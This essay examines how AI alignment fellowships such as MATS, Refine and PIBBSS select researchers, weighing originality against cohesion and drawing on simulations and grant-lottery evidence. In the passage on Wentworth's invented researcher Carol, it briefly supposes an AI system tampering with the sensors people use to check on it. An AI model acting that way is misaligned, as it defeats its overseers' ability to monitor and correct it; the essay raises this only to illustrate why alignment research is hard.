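In late 2025 Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, replied that the median fellow had clearly got worse over the last few cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He acknowledged that they might be better at machine learning, but considered them worse contributors to the field.

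Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows. He said that mentors' ratings, CodeSignal scores and the jobs fellows went on to get had all consistently improved. He agreed that a smaller share of fellows now seemed to be strong Connectors, but thought their number had generally grown with the program. For example, if 6 of 30 fellows were Connectors in an early cohort and 12 of 120 were today, their share would have halved while their number doubled. Kidd attributed the smaller share to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas.

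Habryka also argued that prestige attracts people who learn to look like what selectors want. A falling acceptance rate would then be part of the problem, because more applicants are competing to meet the same criteria. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct but saw it as a strength, since many mentors thought fellows could learn strategy and research taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but he was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about the danger.

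Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher and MATS mentor, doubted that concern about existential risk was the right test for technical researchers. He preferred people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had struck him as shallow, though he acknowledged that deep work is hard to finish in three months. As an intern in 2017, he had spent three months mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, and had little to show for it except some blog posts, but he believed it had helped him think more deeply afterward.

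Ngo thought fellows avoid this kind of work because a visible project does more for their careers. For his latest cohort, he chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole program without much pressure to produce anything. Habryka replied that he had mainly been describing who he would hire at Lightcone, and that he could get excited about a program devoted to understanding intelligence. Their views were therefore closer to each other than to MATS's current emphasis on execution.

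### Which data would settle the dispute?

Mentors' ratings don't show the steady rise that Kidd described. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. The latest cohort was rated highest, with 40% of fellows at 8 or above, compared with 22% in Summer 2024. These figures don't support a steady decline either, but they leave out the earliest cohorts, which Habryka preferred. Mentors also change between cohorts, and may raise their standards as fellows improve.

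Separate ratings for knowledge of AI safety and for alignment with the mission seem closer to what Habryka cares about. But MATS (2026) found that a single general factor explained 60–70% of the variation across the four ratings. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments may rate everything else highly too.

CodeSignal scores provide slight evidence for Habryka's view. In two of the three cohorts, fellows who had scored higher on the programming test got lower ratings for mission alignment (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33) and for knowledge of AI safety (−0.18 and −0.33). In the third, the correlation with mission alignment was weaker, and the one with knowledge of AI safety disappeared. But selection alone could produce a negative correlation between coding skill and commitment among fellows, just as it could between vision and collaborative skill among employees.

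MATS could test Habryka's claim about existential risk by asking every departing fellow to explain the argument and having outsiders grade the answers. For past cohorts, several experts could read final reports from 2022 onward in shuffled order and give each one separate scores for technical quality, strategic understanding and depth. They might guess a report's date from the AI models it mentions, but they would at least apply the same standards to every cohort. Comparing ratings from mentors who have taught in many cohorts would also help, as Habryka suggested.

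Even good data on fellows would not show whether selection had improved, because the applicants and the teaching have changed too. To find out, MATS would need to compare the later work of people it narrowly admitted with that of people it narrowly rejected. Kidd proposed a long-term comparison with SPAR, a remote, part-time program that accepted about 300 people in a recent round. He expected MATS's fellows to have more impact on average, but acknowledged that other differences between the programs could explain it. A better test of the dispute would be to count, for each MATS cohort, the new concepts and agendas that other researchers were using five years later. The first counts, for the 2022 fellows, would be available in 2027.

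## Who can make theoretical progress on alignment?

Every program's alumni may have produced few new research agendas. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argued in December 2024 that the field drives away the people most likely to produce them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he also proposed whom to recruit instead, and other researchers replied with quite different ideas about what a theorist needs.

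### Why people leave hard problems

Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. His essay takes this claim as given, links to arguments for it, and tries to explain how this situation came about.

His main explanation is selection. He illustrates it with two invented newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a program such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges between them. He produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and gets more funding.

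A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. Each round of funding keeps 80% of the people on easy problems, who have results to show, and 20% of the people on hard ones. After two rounds, 32 people are working on easy problems and 2 on hard ones.

Wentworth acknowledges that the mechanism works whether or not the easy problems matter, so someone who thinks Bob's research is valuable can still accept the argument. *AFFINE*, the retrospective on the 2026 theory retreat, describes similar pressure. Its organizers told the 30 participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers eventually had to say outright that they didn't want anything a person could make significant progress on in a month.

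Wentworth's other explanation is that people flinch. Carol, also invented, is working on Alice's problem when she realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether any solution could work without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to an easier version of the problem. Afterward she justifies the switch, for example by reasoning that partial progress is still useful.

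This second explanation is harder to test. Wentworth expects people who flinch to always find some justification, so from the outside Carol looks the same as a researcher who simplified the problem for good reasons. Mathematicians, for example, often solve an easier version of a problem first and learn from it how to solve the original.

### Physicists, or people who can stay confused?

Wentworth puts much of the blame on recruitment. In his view, most newcomers have come through university effective altruism groups, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks any progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He doesn't consider a doctorate necessary, and has only an undergraduate degree. But he thinks doctorates in almost any technical field other than physics, including machine learning, give people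 much less general technical skill. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

His evidence is mostly personal experience. He says physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to approach them immediately, and he gives the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an example. But people who travel to such a conference have usually already found something they want to work on, so they can't show how a typical physicist would do. Seeing an approach is also much easier than making progress with it.

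A commenter who writes as aysja doubted that the hard parts of alignment are hard in the way physics is. In aysja's view, research in a pre-paradigmatic field takes creativity, independence, good judgment about what makes sense, the ability to move between details and the larger structure, and above all a willingness to stay confused. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and he nearly gave up many times, including in the week before he solved it. Because so few people will put up with this, aysja recommended against gathering physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of online essays on reasoning worked better, in aysja's opinion, because its readers selected themselves.

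Wentworth replied that he wanted physicists less for their raw intelligence than for how much applied mathematics they know. People usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles a familiar one and borrowing the tools that worked there. He thought people could learn most of this mathematics on their own if they stayed motivated.

Another commenter pointed out that aysja had given only successful examples. Even if 20 famous scientists were all obsessed with their problems for years, 20,000 forgotten people may have been just as obsessed, in which case obsession would lead to success about one time in a thousand. The same objection applies to examples of physicists who saw promising analogies, since most analogies fail. To find out whether obsession or skill at seeing analogies matters more, researchers would have to record both in a large group of beginners and wait,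 perhaps for a decade, to see who succeeded.

Einstein's example is also weaker evidence for working alone than it first seems. He sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime, though nobody in the discussion knew how many were about physics. When he was stuck on general relativity, he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to help him find the right geometry. A program could look for people who are just as stubborn about a problem and as willing to ask for help with it. Vera is clearly stubborn in this way, and her references might show whether she also asks for help.

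### Who would pay for years without results?

If good theoretical work can go years without visible results, funders have trouble deciding whom to support and defending their choice. Suppose a funder pays 20 theorists $80,000 a year each for five years in the hope of one breakthrough. After two years it has spent $3.2 million and may have seen no results, whether one of the theorists will eventually succeed or all 20 will fail.

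The commenter who raised survivorship bias preferred theorists who could fund themselves or find a way to show their progress. Self-funding restricts theory to people with savings, while having to show progress brings back the pressure Wentworth described, though it may be milder if theorists only have to explain which approaches failed and why. Refine, described below, asked its participants to write something up whenever they abandoned an idea.

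There is now far more money for theory than when Wentworth wrote. In 2024 Kidd, of MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS and explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the main funders of technical safety research had been moving toward applied work. In August 2026 Resolution, a new nonprofit, reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it had received the money for theory and for experiments guided by it. $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

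The grant doesn't solve the problem for beginners. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and doesn't currently intend to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics. A funder can judge the founders by their records but would have only Vera's sixty pages to judge her by, so someone like her still depends on a program that will take a chance on her.

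### Should theorists form a separate community?

Wentworth wanted physicists who moved into alignment to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, where colleagues would reward progress on hard problems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize the ILIAD conference, was flattered by the essay's praise for it but objected to the dismissal of nearly everyone else. He thought some mainstream work was valuable, including research on debate, tools for finding meaningful features inside models, and demonstrations of dangerous behavior that influence policy. He agreed that mathematical research was neglected and might be crucial. But he feared that contempt for other researchers would make it harder to win support for theory, and he expected that any successful theory would succeed by engaging with ordinary AI systems.

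He also quoted Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who now works on the theory of AI models. Shai thought people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that theirs works better, ideally in an experiment, because it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful ideas. Otherwise they risk settling into the role of the outsider who says interesting things but makes no progress.

Others in the discussion defended Wentworth. One argued that mainstream work now has so many people that an additional researcher would do more good working on theory, and that theorists could find it increasingly hard to attract talent or hold a coherent discussion. Another had explained the basic obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers and watched nearly all of them end up on projects that avoided those obstacles.

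A separate community would work much like screening recruits for cohesion based on a shared outlook. It could protect a half-formed theory from people who want quick results. But it would also remove the critics most likely to notice that the theory doesn't describe any real system, and the workplace studies found that teams in contact with outsiders were more innovative. A program can partly protect theorists without isolating them if it gives them a year free of output requirements and invites skeptical experimenters to visit.

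Iliad, the organization behind the conference, has adopted part of Wentworth's proposal. In the *Announcement* of its 2026 programs, Iliad promises to select people for its month-long course by technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. It also hopes to develop new research agendas. Its fellowships are short, however. Iliad (2026) added three more cohorts that year, one of them 11 weeks long, because it expects powerful AI soon. Fellows will therefore have technical range but little time to spend confused about a problem, and many will work in London offices shared with other safety researchers. It is too early to know what they will produce.

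### How Refine tried to create new agendas

Two years before Wentworth's essay, Conjecture recruited people specifically to invent their own research agendas. It hosted the program, called Refine, from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adam Shimi, who led Conjecture's research on how science makes progress, ran it.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains why Refine rejected apprenticeship. No existing approach seemed likely to solve alignment, so the field needed people to try many more. But most programs paired newcomers with established researchers, who passed on their own assumptions about what the problem is. A student whose mentor thinks of an AI system as something that maximizes a score, for example, may never consider describing it another way. Shimi called this kind of program an accelerated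 doctorate, useful for extending existing research agendas but bad for starting new ones.

He also thought the field was discouraging good candidates, who wrongly believed they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. In his view, much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy. So he and Wentworth wanted the same kind of result but would have recruited different people.

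Refine had three selection criteria, in this order of priority:

1. Relentless resourcefulness, a phrase from the startup investor Paul Graham for people who keep trying new approaches until one works.
2. Access to unusual ideas and ways of looking at a problem.
3. Understanding of the alignment problem, which came last because people who didn't understand it at all were unlikely to apply.

None of the three is about getting on with other people. The five people Shimi chose were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two had already been deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

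The participants spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks, each of them proposed ideas and discussed each idea's assumptions, strengths and failings with Shimi. They then either developed the idea or wrote up what they had learned and started another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who could find value in almost any approach and had no agenda for them to join. He also tried not to evaluate participants during the program, because constant judgment wears people down. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, had agreed to assess at least some of the results at the end.

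### None in five

A few weeks after the program ended, Shimi described in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* what the five were doing:

- Two were pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still working out an idea.
- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
- One wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

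Shimi judged that none of the five participants had become researchers with radically different agendas, which was the program's goal. He was happy with much of the rest. Participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, several outside researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply, and all five would highly recommend the program. Other feedback was negative, and the judgment that the program missed its goal was Shimi's, not the outside assessors'.

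He gave three reasons for the failure. The first was a narrow pool of applicants. Conjecture wanted unusual minds but had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so, he said, there was no way he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist.

He also thought he should have selected much harder for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment right away, coping with the emotional and material strain of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants were strong on these overall, but each had at least one to improve. If one applicant in five has each trait, and the traits are unrelated, only one in 625 has all four, so a program with a small, uniform pool may receive no such applications.

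The third reason was the program itself. Shimi had spent much of the time on two ideas from his own work and on giving feedback. In hindsight, he wished the program had included more exercises, looked early for holes in participants' models of the problem, and given a quick tour of existing research. This complicates the case against apprenticeship, because participants who don't know what others have tried may reinvent it, and a generalist mentor who mostly teaches his own ideas can also pass on assumptions.

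None of these reasons concerns friction between participants. Shimi mentions great moments and mutual support, and nothing in his account suggests that looking for unusual thinkers harmed the group. His account therefore doesn't support using Refine as an example of what goes wrong when a program favors originality over cohesion, though one cohort of five people can't show that favoring originality never harms a group.

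Conjecture did not run a second cohort. Shimi thought that running one properly would take more effort, and that MATS was growing and open to some of Refine's ideas. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. He preferred to work on that question himself.

### Was it too early to judge?

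Kidd thinks the ideal training for a Connector takes 12 to 24 months, and Einstein spent ten years on special relativity. By either standard, about four months is much too early to conclude that five people will never produce a new agenda. It is fairer to judge the program at that point, because Refine aimed to produce independent researchers who could start on their own agendas immediately.

At least three of the five stayed close to alignment research. Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how AI models learn, listed Gietelink Oldenziel as a core team member responsible for strategy and outreach. In 2025 Gietelink Oldenziel announced a second ILIAD conference and an event at Carnegie Mellon University on the mathematical foundations of agents. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a new organization of that name for research on those foundations.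 Linsefors was a mentor at the AFFINE retreat in 2026. According to AFFINE, two of the three people on the retreat's core team came from Orthogonal.

These are considerable achievements, but they don't clearly overturn Shimi's verdict. Timaeus credits its agenda to Murfet, who was not at Refine. Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shares MIRI's view of the risk from AI, although groups that agree about a danger can still approach it very differently. The alumni seem to have had more influence by building organizations where other people do theory. Shimi's measure didn't count that, but an organization that supports ten theorists for five years might do more for new ideas than one more independent researcher.

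It's also unclear how much of this Refine caused. Two of the five were already deeply involved in the field, and Shimi knew of no figures from similar programs to compare his with. Even if he was right about all five, the sample is tiny. A program in which each participant had a 10% chance of success would still have no successes among five participants 59% of the time. The result is good evidence only against success rates above about 45%, which nobody should have expected. Researchers would need about 435 participants from each program, or 87 cohorts the size of Refine's, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% one.

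So Refine can't show whether recruiting for originality works. It is more useful for lessons that don't depend on the final count, such as where Conjecture advertised and what participants said they lacked.

### What PIBBSS found by recruiting from other fields

PIBBSS has done much more than Refine to widen the pool. Its first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows, including about five philosophers, four neuroscientists, four people from physics or complex systems, three biologists and two economists. The fellows read about AI risk together for six weeks before the program began. Each then worked with an alignment researcher for 12 weeks on a question that drew on the fellow's field, such as how brains generate their own rewards.

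In its retrospective, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 had made interesting progress on a promising line of research. "Interesting progress" is a far lower bar than a radically different agenda, so this result is not directly comparable to none in five, and the organizers were again judging their own program. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

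The main disappointment was how little the fellows wrote for others to read. PIBBSS thought this was partly because academics wanted to produce papers, which take longer than forum posts. Fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure. Like Refine, PIBBSS had trouble attracting people from law, political theory and other theoretical social sciences, although it had set out to recruit from many disciplines. Inviting every field to apply evidently doesn't attract people who don't see what alignment has to do with their work.

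By 2024, PIBBSS fellows were more senior on average, and more of them finished with nearly publishable work. PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the results at least 7 out of 10. One mentor described a fellow's project as a 70th-percentile paper in its area, which is respectable for a newcomer but not a breakthrough. In its retrospective, PIBBSS also listed cohesion within the cohort as something to improve. It had cut its closing retreat to save money and hopes to bring it back. The retreat might make the group closer without changing whom PIBBSS admits.

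Experienced fellows bring technical knowledge and know how to finish a project. They also bring habits and career incentives from their old field. In 2022, PIBBSS identified these as a reason some fellows had less time or chose safer kinds of output. PIBBSS aims its 2026 winter fellowship at people at doctoral or postdoctoral level, but encourages anyone with comparable research experience to apply.

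Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until mid-2024, wrote in reply to Kidd that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research output after two years. She had seen many intriguing theories lead nowhere because their inventors lacked feedback on whether they were making progress. PIBBSS therefore began to favor theory that could yield testable predictions about real systems, and to admit a few experimental researchers. Kidd worried that PIBBSS would drift into mainstream work and lose its value as a place for strange ideas.

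Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether a program that wanted quick feedback from current systems would have admitted Darwin, Shannon or Sadi Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines. Lucas Teixeira, then research director at PIBBSS, thought it would have, since Carnot and Shannon had probably learned a lot from the industries of their day. The disagreement is partly about timing, because Carnot could look at steam engines but nobody can yet examine a superintelligent machine. A theorist who tests every idea on today's models may discard one that only applies to later systems.

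The clearest success that Kidd credits to PIBBSS is Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must remember of the past to predict the future. Shai applied it to what happens inside language models, and he and Paul Riechers now lead an organization called Simplex. According to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, Shai has more than a decade of experience in neuroscience, while Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. Riechers is therefore almost exactly the kind of person Wentworth wanted to recruit.

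The case fits Wentworth's account of progress, in which people borrow tools from a field they know well. It also fits Ammann's, because the theory makes predictions that researchers can check in real models. But it is one success chosen in hindsight from several dozen fellows, and Ammann noted that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS supported them. To find more such cases, a program may have to look for people who already have a partly developed theory.

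*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzed more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including PIBBSS and MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. The figure is preliminary, and it doesn't show how original the fellows are, because it counts someone who repeats standard experiments the same as someone who founds a new line of research.

### Does AI that proves theorems change whom to recruit?

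For most of this debate, everyone assumed that theorists would prove their own theorems. In 2026, AI systems began to prove important ones. That June, Resolution gave the dramatic example of AI disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. People had developed the automation behind such results interactively, then ran it unattended on a large set of well-defined problems. Coding agents had also improved so fast since late 2025 that AI could now run experiments. The AFFINE organizers found Claude Fable much better at technical mathematics than Claude Opus 4.8.

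When AI settles a famous conjecture, people have already stated the problem precisely, and anyone with enough skill can check the answer. Alignment theory often has neither a precise problem nor a checkable answer. A model might correctly prove a hundred theorems from Vera's definition of a goal even if the definition leaves out the kinds of goals that make AI dangerous. Resolution argued that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models didn't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. The AFFINE organizers similarly expect progress to be limited by the supply of people who can find the right questions. Both groups want to attract theorists, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

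One test of open-ended research gives it some independent support. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. A companion article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, mentions a lack of creativity and judgment, which more targeted training might overcome.

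Two questions are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of approaches that differ from their own. Still, the agents managed the engineering but failed at the part of research that Resolution thinks people do best. The researchers plan to repeat these tests regularly, which should show how quickly the agents catch up.

This evidence should shift selection away from skill at proving things and toward skill at deciding what is worth proving. A clever proof in an application is now weaker evidence of the applicant's ability. Some of what Wentworth valued in physicists may also be getting easier to come by, because a model can suggest a tool from a branch of mathematics the researcher has never studied. That would favor selecting for the traits aysja lists. But theorists still need technical range to check the work, because those who can't follow the mathematics will have trouble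 noticing when a model has replaced the hard problem with an easier one.

Long training is risky because AI is advancing quickly. If Colin's main strength is running experiments that others design, AI may do much of his work before he finishes a second fellowship. Vera is at risk too. Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, so a Connector who needs 24 months to develop might finish just as models become able to choose good questions too. Still, the founders think successful automation makes new ideas and research directions more valuable, and they worry that their own hiring could leave fewer opportunities for the young researchers who might supply them.

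AI could also shorten the years a theorist spends with nothing to show. A program could give Vera access to an AI model for a month to work out what follows from her definition, which might once have taken her a year. If the definition contradicted itself or counted a thermostat and a chess program as having the same goal, she would learn that early and could try to repair it. Selectors could then judge her by how she responded, long before anyone knew whether the theory was right.

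## Which selection rules could keep both originality and a working group?

A program that admits someone like Vera bears the loss if her theory fails, but everyone in the field can use the theory if it succeeds. The field therefore has more reason to take such chances than any one program does. Simulations of how groups reach agreement suggest what the field loses when no program takes them.

### Why slow learners help an organization

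March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization of 50 people with beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. On each fact, a person starts out with a random view or no opinion. The organization also has a "code", meaning its official beliefs, which is blank at first. In an alignment program, the code would be roughly what the reading list and senior staff take for granted. The simulation then repeats two steps:

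1. Wherever the code has an opinion that a member doesn't share, the member adopts the code's view with a fixed probability.
2. The code moves toward the majority view among the members who are right about more facts than the code is.

Nobody in the model can check the facts directly, so the code improves only by learning from members who disagree with it and happen to be right. Eventually everyone agrees, though some of what they agree on may be false.

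Organizations whose members adopted the code slowly ended up knowing more. If members who disagree with the code on some point have a 0.9 probability of adopting its position each round, only 1% will still disagree after two rounds. At 0.1, 81% will, which leaves much more time to update the code from their beliefs. Mixing fast and slow learners also worked better than having everyone learn at the average speed. Slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, but fast learners gained most from it, so members have little personal reason to learn slowly.

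New recruits can play the same role. Moderate turnover improved the code when members adopted it quickly, even though newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. But March's recruits had random beliefs, and he points out that turnover would help much less if their beliefs were already close to the code. A program that ranked applicants by agreement with its own views would lose much of this benefit. The model is too simple to show how large the loss would be, since real researchers can test some beliefs themselves.

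### When sharing results leads a community astray

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of researchers choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. In each round, every researcher applies the method that looks better to them 1,000 times. They update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone abandons the better method, nobody collects more data on it, and the community can't discover its mistake.

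Zollman compared communities where everyone hears from everyone with rings where each researcher hears from two neighbors. The rings settled on the better method more often. In a fully connected community, a few unlucky results could lead everyone to abandon the better method at once, while in a ring some researchers would keep using it.

His historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, but it used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacteria well. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it decades later and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

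Communities could also avoid settling too early if their members shared everything but started with strong opinions. Combining strong opinions with poor communication was harmful because the researchers often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), tested how much the result depends on Zollman's settings. The ring had a clear advantage only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and very little difference between the methods. With ten researchers, the advantage disappeared once the better method succeeded 52.5% of the time and the other 50%. With 100 researchers and a much smaller difference between the methods, fully connected communities chose correctly 99.12% of the time and rings 100%, but rings took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for fully connected communities.

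Alignment theory has few researchers, little data and rival ideas that are hard to tell apart, so it could be one of the cases where the effect holds. But researchers in the model learn whether each attempt succeeded, which alignment theorists rarely do. Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better remedies than withholding results, such as having researchers keep testing a theory that looks unpromising.

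*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) models communities whose members copy theories that seem successful. These communities were good at discarding the worst theories, but their best theories were worse because they explored fewer alternatives.

### Cohesive programs in a varied field

A field can have this variety even if each program is cohesive. One program might choose people who want to study the mathematics of agents, and another might choose people who think theory should start from experiments on language models. People within each program could get on well and still disagree with those in the other.

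Suppose each agenda has an 80% chance of being a dead end. If five programs all back the same one, there is an 80% chance that all five fail. If each program backs a different agenda, and the agendas succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to about 33%. March makes a similar point about companies: several independent projects will probably do worse on average than one coordinated effort, but the best of them may do better.

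Alignment programs are not fully independent of one another. They draw on many of the same applicants, funders and referees, and they hire one another's alumni. If five programs ask the same senior researchers who is promising, they will reject the same people. A funder that supports several programs can look for approaches that none of them is backing.

Variety among programs also doesn't help applicants whose outlook matches none of them, which is likely for someone with a very new idea. At least some programs therefore need rules that can admit such applicants.

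### A conduct floor in place of a fit ranking

In the earlier calculations, a conduct floor cost far less originality than rejecting half of all applicants on fit.

A program can also protect its ranking of applicants by checking conduct last. The Danish program Villum Experiment, which funds unconventional research, gives reviewers anonymous proposals. According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), a final CV screening can disqualify applicants but can't otherwise change the ranking. An alignment program could treat references the same way, checking them only after ranking the proposals, so that a warm reference couldn't lift a likable applicant above one with better work.

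The main danger is that the floor rises over time. If "evidence of harm" comes to include a complaint that someone was tiring in meetings, the floor becomes a screen for cohesion. Programs can guard against this by listing which behaviors count as harm before they read any applications, and by letting applicants answer accusations. The list wouldn't include being "exhausting", as Vera's collaborator called her.

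A floor leaves nearly all the applicants in the running, so the program still needs a way to choose among them.

### Admission on one reader's strong support

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the others instead of relying on average scores. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes this "golden ticket" as a way to fund a proposal that one reviewer finds exceptionally promising but fears the panel will overlook. Each reviewer gets only one ticket per call for proposals, so they have a reason to save it for something special. The Villum Foundation uses a version of this rule in its Villum Experiment programme and tries to fund every application that receives a ticket.

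Reviewers would often have an otherwise unfunded proposal to use a golden ticket on. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites Swiss data in which 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

Many scientists would like funders to take risks on proposals that divide reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, biomedical researchers ranked real project abstracts that came with invented reviewer scores. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale if the variance of the scores was 1 higher. Those closest to a project's topic liked disagreement most, and following their preferences would change about 10% of funding decisions. The experiment did not follow any projects to see how they turned out, so it shows only what scientists prefer.

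Wang did look at outcomes, in a field close to alignment. Wang studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and identified which of them various rules would have chosen if the conference had accepted 10% more. Wang then compared the later citations of those papers with those of papers chosen by lottery.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery |
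| --- | --- |
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 points higher, which could be chance |
| One score far above the others, after adjusting for the average | 1.1 points lower, which could be chance |

The last rule is the closest to a golden ticket, and it did about as well as a lottery. Both one reviewer's enthusiasm and the other reviewers' doubts were informative. Ranking by the highest single score did nearly as well as ranking by the average, so a program that gives the most weight to each applicant's most enthusiastic reviewer may lose little in average quality.

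The comparison doesn't settle whether golden tickets find breakthroughs. They are meant to catch rare, exceptional projects, and a rule that picked nine failures and one field-founding paper could look mediocre on average. Wang didn't test how often each rule found such extreme successes, and couldn't find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers. Reviewers with a real ticket might also use it for reasons their scores don't capture. But nobody has yet shown that lone supporters pick better work than average scores do.

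The final stage at MATS already resembles a golden ticket, because an applicant needs to win over only one stream. A mentor who chooses someone must also supervise them for twelve weeks, whereas a reviewer can give a high score without taking on any further work. That commitment should make mentors choose more carefully, but it may also tempt them to choose people who are pleasant to supervise.

### Drawing lots above a threshold

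When reviewers can't reliably rank good applicants, a program can set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists funders that have done this, including the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand.

Luck already matters much in ordinary review. Wang cites an analysis that simulated how 2,705 Australian grant applications would have fared with different reviewers. Of the 620 applications that won funding, 59% would have missed out in some simulations. Only 9% of all applications won funding in every simulation.

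The British Academy, which supports research in the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots for its small grants since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70% and that around 60% of them passed the threshold. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so the lottery seems mainly to have changed who applied. It is too early to know what the funded research will achieve.

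The Austrian program 1000 Ideas gives more evidence about what lotteries fund. Its jury judges anonymous proposals for risky research, and the final decisions are partly random. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation that compared the program with the same funder's ordinary grants. Past citations mattered less for success in 1000 Ideas, while novelty and work across disciplines mattered more. The funded projects also varied more in how often they were cited.

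A random draw can't favor novelty, so the novel projects must have reached the final pool because of who applied and what the jury accepted. Because the final choice was random, they also avoided a ranking that might have put them last.

A program that holds a lottery among its top scorers may lose little originality. In the earlier example, taking the top 50 of 1,000 applicants on a score with a validity of 0.3 admitted 1.9 of the ten most original. Drawing 50 names at random from the top 100 would admit about 1.5 on average. If the score did not predict originality within the top 100, both methods would admit the same number on average.

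Lotteries also let staff measure how much a program helps by comparing the later work of applicants who won and lost the draw, since the two groups differ only by chance. Because the draw ignores scores, fellows' scores would also vary more than usual, making it easier to check whether those with higher scores did better.

In a lottery, a clearly stronger applicant can lose to a weaker one. A lottery also doesn't keep out harmful people, so a program has to check conduct before the draw.

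### Ten applicants for three places

Suppose three readers score ten applicants from 1 to 10, and the program has three places. Reference checks have found good evidence that one applicant, Boris, harassed a junior colleague. The program could admit the three applicants with the highest average scores, or let each reader admit a favorite. It could also reject Boris, set a minimum average of 6 and choose three at random from those who remain.

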